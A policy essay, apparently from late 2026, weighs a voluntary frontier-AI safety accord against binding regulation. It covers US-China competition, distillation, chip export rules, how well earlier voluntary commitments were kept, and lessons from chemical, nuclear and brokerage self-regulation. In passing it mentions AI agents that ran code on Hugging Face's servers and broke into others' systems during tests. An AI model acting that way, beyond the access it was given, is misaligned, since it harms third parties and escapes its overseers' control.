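The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it does not authorize agencies to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The review window is also limited to 30 days, so a developer can release a model before the testers have finished, as Tech Times noted in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

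The review covers only hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for it, even if the model often ignored its instructions or was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology. The accord covers both of those risks but involves no government testers. A company that took part in both the review and the accord would have a reasonable set of checks, but it could drop out of either at any time.

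Dario Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies having to govern themselves, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Ten months later he signed the accord, under which AI companies oversee themselves.

### The argument from competition

Trump, Mike Johnson and Sacks have each made parts of the case against binding rules. It has four premises.

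1. The United States leads. Trump said on 26 September that it was "leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Sacks had put the lead at only six to nine months in June, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.
2. Binding rules would slow American companies. Johnson told CNN on 13 September that regulation could "smother American innovation", as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Sacks warned against "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them.
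3. China would not slow down too. Johnson opposed a moratorium "because China will overlap us". In July Sacks wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the added risk. Trump said on the day of the signing that the race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place", Rugaber and colleagues reported. The White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits.

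Trump and Sacks disagree about the size of America's lead over China. If the lead is large, American companies can accept some delay and still stay ahead. Sacks's figures make the case for deregulation more urgent, and he thinks "every month counts".

The two most specific warnings also concern strong measures. Johnson was answering a question about a slowdown, and Sacks was attacking government approval of new models. A law that required the accord's audits or prompt reports of incidents would not impose a slowdown or require government approval. Sacks separately objects to mild measures because they may become stricter. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that in August he called a self-regulatory body for AI a "Trojan horse" because its voluntary standards could become mandatory. The accord creates no such body, which may be why he could praise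 it.

Johnson's hopes for self-regulation seem to depend on the threat of stricter rules, but companies have less reason to regulate themselves if the officials who could regulate them keep promising not to. On the morning of the signing, he hoped that any guardrails would be voluntary and said the companies "see the handwriting on the wall", according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). That evening, he promised that Congress would keep "steady hands" on the issue but offered no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

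### How far ahead American models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Other measures showed the performance gap narrowing rapidly in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3 percent, according to the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

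Percentages like these can be misleading. If one model scores 97 on a test and another scores 94, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the second model fails twice as often. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46 to 47 in late 2026 on a harder set of tests, the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, so its score was about a fifth lower.

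The gap also depends on the skill. Sacks raised the alarm in July because Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind comparisons of how well they built the visible parts of websites. It was also about 40 percent cheaper. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the top American models at hacking, although a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, suggested that inexpensive Chinese models might nearly match Fable there too. The government tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included writing a working attack on a known weakness in a program. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026)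 in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In October the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was still six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

So the United States leads, and Sacks's estimate fits the evidence better than Trump's "by a lot". But all these tests compare released models, so they provide little evidence about what either side uses internally.

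### What rules would cost in time and money

A rule's effect on the American lead over China depends on whether the rule delays releases or slows development. Suppose that Chinese models trail by seven months and that a law requires American companies to wait 30 days before releasing each model. The companies can train their next models during the wait, so the delays do not add up. The lead in released models falls from seven months to six and stays there.

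A rule that slowed development by 10 percent would do more harm, because the United States would lose another 1.2 months of its lead every year and have none left in just under six years. A complete halt would end the lead in seven months.

This simple model supports the administration's position on a moratorium. It also gives some support to critics of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants after each much stronger AI model. A company that made two such advances a year would lose four to six months of that year if it could do no useful work without the new model. The real loss would be smaller because the company could keep working with its older models.

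But the model gives almost no support to the case against compulsory audits, board committees or incident reports, because companies can do all of these while they continue training, so the cost would be mostly money. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used language models to estimate the work required by an early version of New York's RAISE Act, and got between 1,070 and 2,810 hours for a company's first year. Even at $300 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $840,000. Thorough outside testing costs much more, but the $200 million a year that Anthropic plans to spend on its work with Accenture is only about 0.3 percent of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

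Sacks has a better argument about how agencies behave. Officials will be blamed if they approve a dangerous model, but nobody may notice the benefits lost if they delay a safe one, so a 30-day review could grow into a much longer one. Congress could limit the delay by letting the company go ahead if the agency has not objected by a deadline. American merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger usually wait 30 days and can then complete it unless the government asks for more information or sues.

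### Why China has been catching up

Gary Marcus replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap, but not because the United States had too much AI regulation. The timing supports Marcus. The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026, when no federal law required frontier developers to test their models and California's law was only months old, so regulation cannot explain much of the narrowing. Sacks can still argue that new rules would make things worse.

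Part of the explanation is distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce those answers independently. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

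Its importance is disputed. One unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence also credits Chinese companies with an approach that gets more out of less computing power.

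If the official is right, Johnson's fear that China would overtake a slower United States is harder to justify. A company that relies on copying can get close to the leader but cannot easily pass it. A short wait before release would also delay the Chinese copy, since a model cannot be copied before it comes out, so the lead might not shrink. Johnson's argument becomes stronger the more Chinese companies discover for themselves.

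Chips are the other large factor, and the administration has used binding rules to control access to them. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chinese companies had avoided earlier export controls by renting restricted chips in other countries. The new rule treats such access as an export that needs a license, and cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get one or end the access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

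That article cites estimates by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, and that the rule has delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of cloud business. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* by Stewart (2026).

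The export rule seems to be working quickly. The rule and stricter blocks on distillation from OpenAI and Anthropic are delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Moonshot could fall from six months behind to 12 or more. If that forecast is right, the rule could add six months to the lead, while a 30-day wait before release would shorten it by at most one month.

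The administration therefore accepts binding rules, and billions of dollars in lost business, when it expects the rules to preserve the US lead. But its record on chips is mixed. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, which Nvidia could already sell there.

Some safety rules could also protect the lead. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights, the numbers a company obtains by training it, could wipe out years of advantage in a day. A law requiring strong protection for the weights would serve both safety and competition.

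### China's own rules

China already has something close to the approval requirement that Sacks fears. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. An official standard specifies at least 2,000 test questions for the model's output, and the model should decline at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it ought to refuse. Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones while these rules were in force.

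The main purpose of the rules is political control. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", but research and models that are not available to the public in China are exempt. The rules were not designed for agents that break into other companies' servers. China's experience shows that a country can catch up while checking models before release, but not that China would accept limits on how powerful its models become.

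Sacks's argument is stronger for open-weight models. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, no American regulator can recall it, and a criminal in Ohio can run it on rented computers, so an American law would not remove that danger. But open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, so careful handling of the strongest American models still gives hospitals and banks about half a year to repair their systems.

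### Whether losing the lead is worse than the risk

A rule is worth having if it reduces the expected harm from accidents by more than it increases the expected harm from losing the lead:

*a* × *H* > *b* × *L*

Here *a* is the reduction in the chance of a disaster, *H* is the harm a disaster would do, *b* is the increase in the chance of losing the lead, and *L* is the harm from losing it. Trump emphasizes *L*, which could be very large if China gained a decisive military advantage. Sacks argues that *a* × *H* is small, because there is "very little evidence" of imminent catastrophe and much of the fear is "moral panic". Neither says much about *b*. A rule that hardly changes the chance of losing the lead may be worth having even if losing it would be terrible. Audits would probably raise that chance very little, while a long moratorium would probably raise it a lot.

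Sacks made his remark about the evidence in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. He also said he was open to evidence. Some evidence of reckless agents emerged that summer, but not of a catastrophe.

Critics also doubt that a lead would last long enough to justify giving up safety rules. The law professor Gilad Abiri calls trading these rules for dominance the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), he argues that national security requires stronger rules, because capabilities spread between countries within months while the dangers of weak oversight remain. Supporters of deregulation reply that even a few months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself quickly. But fast self-improvement would also leave less time to notice a flaw, so it would increase both the value of a lead and the danger of weak oversight.

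A related objection is that incidents also shrink the lead. OpenAI has already shelved a model, Anthropic has cut its evaluations off from the internet, and both face federal subpoenas. A worse accident could delay the companies far longer than an audit would.

Nuclear power is a cautionary example. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no confirmed deaths, but regulators did not approve construction of another American reactor until 2012. The accident was only one reason, since orders had already been falling and construction costs were rising.

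Defenders of the policy can reply that companies have strong reasons to prevent accidents that would hurt them, and that a frightened public should not set the pace of AI development. Johnson also reported that executives at the lunch had linked progress in safety to progress in general. "When innovation continues, safety innovation continues as well," he said in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). This is partly true, since better models can help monitor other models. But self-interest did not make OpenAI stop its tests in June, and an accident at one company can bring new restrictions on all six.

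### The talks with Xi Jinping

If China agreed to slow down, much of the case against binding rules would no longer apply. Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the fall of 2026 but did not agree on any limit to what companies may build.

Xi visited Washington in the week before the accord. The two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House. It is less clear how far the plans for the channel had got. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) described a commitment only to discuss how to notify each other, and quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

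Trump played down even this much. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on 26 September. On the day of the signing, he was asked again about working with China and answered, "Why would I want to do anything?"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Yet Trump also said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released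 after the talks included that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026). The agreement would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump has reasons to be reluctant. A limit on the strongest models would constrain the United States first and give China time to catch up, so China gives up little when Xi appeals for cooperation. Verification is also hard, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are, and American officials failed to keep track of a large number of the chips their own country exported.

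A country usually has more to offer in a negotiation while it is ahead. The United States could relax some of its chip restrictions in return for inspections of large Chinese data centers, which are difficult to hide because they use so much power. If the American lead is only six to nine months, waiting to negotiate may weaken the American position.

An incident channel requires much less trust than a limit. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for avoiding collisions at sea and on regular meetings to review incidents, without either side giving up ships. The United States could use a similar arrangement for AI to tell Beijing that an attack on a Chinese hospital came from a runaway American test and not from the US military. The main weakness of such channels is that the other side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's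 defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

The channel would also depend on how quickly companies find and report problems. After OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers, the company took a week to learn that they were responsible. If an American developer's agents did the same to a Chinese company, the White House could not warn Beijing until the developer had found and reported the problem. The accord's first two layers could therefore matter to relations with China.

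## How earlier voluntary commitments performed

The accord will help in relations with China, or anywhere else, only if companies keep promises that nobody can easily enforce. Five of its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) made similar voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, and all six have joined international commitments first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Researchers have scored the companies on both sets of commitments.

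### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration announced the commitments in July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. xAI did not sign.

The companies promised to share information about risks, protect their models' weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and have internal and external red teams attack their models. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

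Unlike the accord, the 2023 text specified which models it covered. The July version covered models more powerful overall than any then released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best model, which made more sense for companies far from the frontier.

The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Some called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

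### What the companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to its models' weights only to employees who need it for their jobs. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers independently answered every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

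The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The five companies that later signed the accord averaged 71 percent. Besides OpenAI, they were Anthropic (80), Google (77), Meta (67) and Nvidia (50).

The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because it scores Palantir inconsistently. Meta and Nvidia both scored zero. Companies have good reason to be discreet about security, but at least one company had answered each question publicly, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

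Some of the questions resemble the accord's layers. All five future signatories could show that they had used outside red teams. But only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, could show that they had given a trust and safety team adequate resources or authority, which is close to what the accord's second layer requires. By contrast, all 16 had reported their models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models.

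The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them. Some scores are also too high. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 percent partly because companies that generated no audio or images passed automatically.

The study also cannot show what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments better fit its existing practices.

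They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role in the industry and let the public verify compliance, for example through a report six months after signing. The accord's text meets none of these recommendations, though the December deadlines are more precise. A six-month report on the accord would be due at the end of March 2027.

### Seoul and Paris

In May 2024, 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by a summit in France in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The accord has no comparable promise to stop.

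The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies got an F. xAI had published only a draft of its framework by the deadline and did not finish it until August.

Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined after the summit. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The 12 included all six of the accord's future signatories. Six companies, including France's Mistral, had published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

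The frameworks themselves were weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that they still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

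A company can also rewrite its own framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Revisions can improve a policy, and one that never changed would soon be out of date. But a limit is a weak restraint if the company can change it on its own when it is about to reach it.

Companies have also fallen short on promises to allow outside testing. At a British summit in November 2023, several developers agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three of the four main developers had reportedly not done so by spring 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

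The newest set of commitments is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain joined within a day, while the Japanese company Sakana AI disappeared from the list. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only accord signatories among them. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

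The Paris Call goes further than the accord in some ways. Developers commit to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also accept oversight by national authorities and agree to publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive. But developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could probably keep its current practices. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks force.

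| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | The accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Main duties | Red-teaming, information sharing, security and five others | Set limits on risk and stop if a model would exceed them | Four layers of checks | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down |
| Dates | To begin immediately | Frameworks due by February 2025 | None in the text, first deadlines set in December | None |
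| What companies publish | Reports on their models | Frameworks and how they carry them out | Nothing required | Known risks and non-sensitive findings |
| Penalties | None | None | None | None |

The Seoul commitments called for a public document by a set date, so within days of the deadline a watchdog group could name the companies that had fallen short. All six of the accord's signatories eventually published theirs. It is much harder to tell whether they would obey their own limits, because that requires information from inside the companies.

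### The chemical industry's code

Other industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans' opinion of the whole chemical industry fell. Its trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash compared such codes and found that they emerge in industries the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe. The accord fits that pattern, since it was signed after a summer of break-ins.

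Responsible Care included more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. A member had to reduce its waste but could decide by how much, and using less office paper could count. Members assessed themselves once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

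King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the results with federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined polluted more than similar companies to begin with, and there was no evidence that joining made them improve faster. Members improved significantly more slowly than the rest of the industry, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

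Members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to rule this out with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join, since these should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

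King and Lenox had suggested that a code could have this effect by acting as a "smoke screen." Membership can make careless companies look like careful ones, so they face less outside pressure to improve. The accord could do the same if all six signatories announce four layers of checks and nobody can compare the quality of those checks.

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' plants with others before and after the change. Their preliminary results showed no statistically significant effect on emissions. The certifiers checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, but did not limit how much it could emit. The accord's auditors have a similarly narrow job.

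Some evidence also favors such programs. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants reduced pollution more than others did. In a companion study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care made serious accidents less likely. The reason may be that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. If so, AI companies will probably take more care to prevent failures that hurt them than those that hurt others.

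### Nuclear plants and stockbrokers

The American nuclear industry has a better record. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but presents them to the companies' chief executives at an annual meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can shut a plant down. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

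Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. It is hard to know how much of this was due to INPO, because every reactor operator belonged to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and federal rules also became stricter in those years. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for a 1994 book, gave it much of the credit. He described the companies as "hostages of each other", because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

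Stockbrokers have regulated themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, since Congress authorized the arrangement in 1938. Their self-regulatory body can expel a broker from the business, but it once missed a serious problem in a market it ran.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined price quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks they almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. When newspapers reported the finding that May, dealers in several major stocks began to use odd eighths almost at once. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and in 1996 it censured the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's self-regulatory body,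 for failing to enforce its rules. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years, and later became part of FINRA.

The brokers' body had enough power to punish dealers but did not look hard enough for problems. Two outsiders found the problem because researchers had access to the price quotes, and a federal agency could then force the body to change.

### When breaking a promise pays

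A simple model helps explain these results. Let *C* be what a company saves by breaking a promise, *p* the chance of detection, and *L* what the company loses if someone detects the breach. Breaking the promise pays when

*C* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a company has promised to monitor all its tests but can save $50 million a year by leaving its monitors off during half of them. Outsiders have a 5 percent chance of discovering this, and the company would then lose $200 million in business. The expected loss is only $10 million, so the company gains by breaking its promise. Keeping the promise would make financial sense only if the chance of detection were above 25 percent.

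The table shows what might change this. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | *p* | *L* | Expected loss | Does saving $50 million pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public promise with no checks | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | Yes |
| An audit that only the board sees | 40% | $20 million | $8 million | Yes |
| The same audit, published | 40% | $200 million | $80 million | No |
| A regulator that can delay a release | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | No |

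The private audit makes detection much more likely, but when only its own directors find out, the company loses little beyond the cost of repairs and some difficult meetings. Its expected loss is only about $18 million, even including the 5 percent chance that outsiders discover the breach. Publishing the audit makes the company's loss from the same discovery ten times as large. A regulator can deter the company while detecting far fewer breaches, because it can impose a much larger loss.

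Vague promises also lower *p*, because an outsider who discovers the facts must still persuade others that they amount to a breach, and the accused company can usually find someone to defend it. The two researchers who scored the 2023 commitments initially disagreed on about a quarter of their answers, even though they had worked out criteria for each question.

The model fits the three industries fairly well. In Responsible Care's early years, both *p* and *L* were low because companies assessed themselves and none were expelled. For INPO's members, inspections, insurance premiums and a regulator that could close a plant raised both. At Nasdaq, *L* was potentially high, but *p* stayed low until two economists examined the quotes.

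Companies do not always calculate this way. Some executives keep a promise because they gave their word, and some breaches happen because nobody was paying attention. Keeping a promise can also save a company money, for example by preventing an explosion. *C* is then negative, and no penalty is necessary.

### What the model implies for the accord

The accord is closest to the private audit in the table, because the auditor reports to a board committee and the company does not have to publish anything. Existing law adds something to *L*, but mainly if a company misleads customers or investors about its audits.

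The savings from breaking a promise can also be far larger than $50 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 10 percent, delaying its release by a month would cost about $560 million. Even if the company were certain to be caught and lose $200 million, it would still come out ahead by releasing on time. The accord is therefore more likely to get companies to hire auditors, which is cheap by comparison, than to hold back a model because of what the auditors find.

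A regulator ready to step in if voluntary commitments fail could change this, but the White House has promised not to limit AI development. The threat of stricter rules comes mainly from the new Congress and the states.

The accord has an advantage over Responsible Care because its six members are few enough for each to notice what the others do, while Responsible Care had about 180. Each AI company's fortunes also depend to some extent on how the others behave.

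However, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost nothing by helping each other. The accord's signatories compete for the same customers and employees, so they may not want to show each other their weaknesses. They also cannot freely punish one another, because antitrust law, as King and Lenox pointed out, often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on its own members.

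The signatories could still grade companies as INPO does. Independent inspectors could assess each company's controls and read the grades aloud at the regular meetings the accord already calls for. The signatories would not have to publish secrets or fine anyone. This would raise *L* less than publication would, but probably more than a report that stays inside one company, because few chief executives want five competitors to hear that their company came last.

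### From voluntary promises to law

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that they let companies find out which duties are practical, and that lawmakers can then make those duties compulsory for everyone. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, observed that Responsible Care had much in common with rules that Congress later added to the Clean Air Act. Those rules require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what a disaster would look like and plan how to prevent one. Laws and regulations covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite.

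AI safety frameworks have followed the same path more quickly. Companies voluntarily promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish them, and California made this a legal duty for large developers the next year. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers something to copy, but companies seem to have improved them only under legal pressure.

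The history of Responsible Care is only limited evidence that voluntary codes lead to laws. Congress was already debating the Clean Air Act when the chemical companies were designing their code, and Bhopal had created pressure for both, so the law might have passed without the code. A voluntary code can also reduce the pressure for a law. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, described Responsible Care as a response to the industry's poor public image, and a company can improve its image without reducing its pollution.

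Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called the 2023 White House commitments a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but wanted formal regulation to back them up, Computer Weekly reported. Congress had not required frontier developers to keep the White House commitments when the companies returned there more than three years later to sign another voluntary agreement.

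The accord could be more useful to lawmakers than its predecessors because it requires outside audits. By the end of 2027, the six companies should know what an audit costs, how long it takes, how much access an auditor needs and which kinds of fault it finds. Congress would need these details to write a sensible audit law, and the companies could share most of them without revealing how their models work. If the companies keep them private, lawmakers will have to gather almost all of this information themselves.
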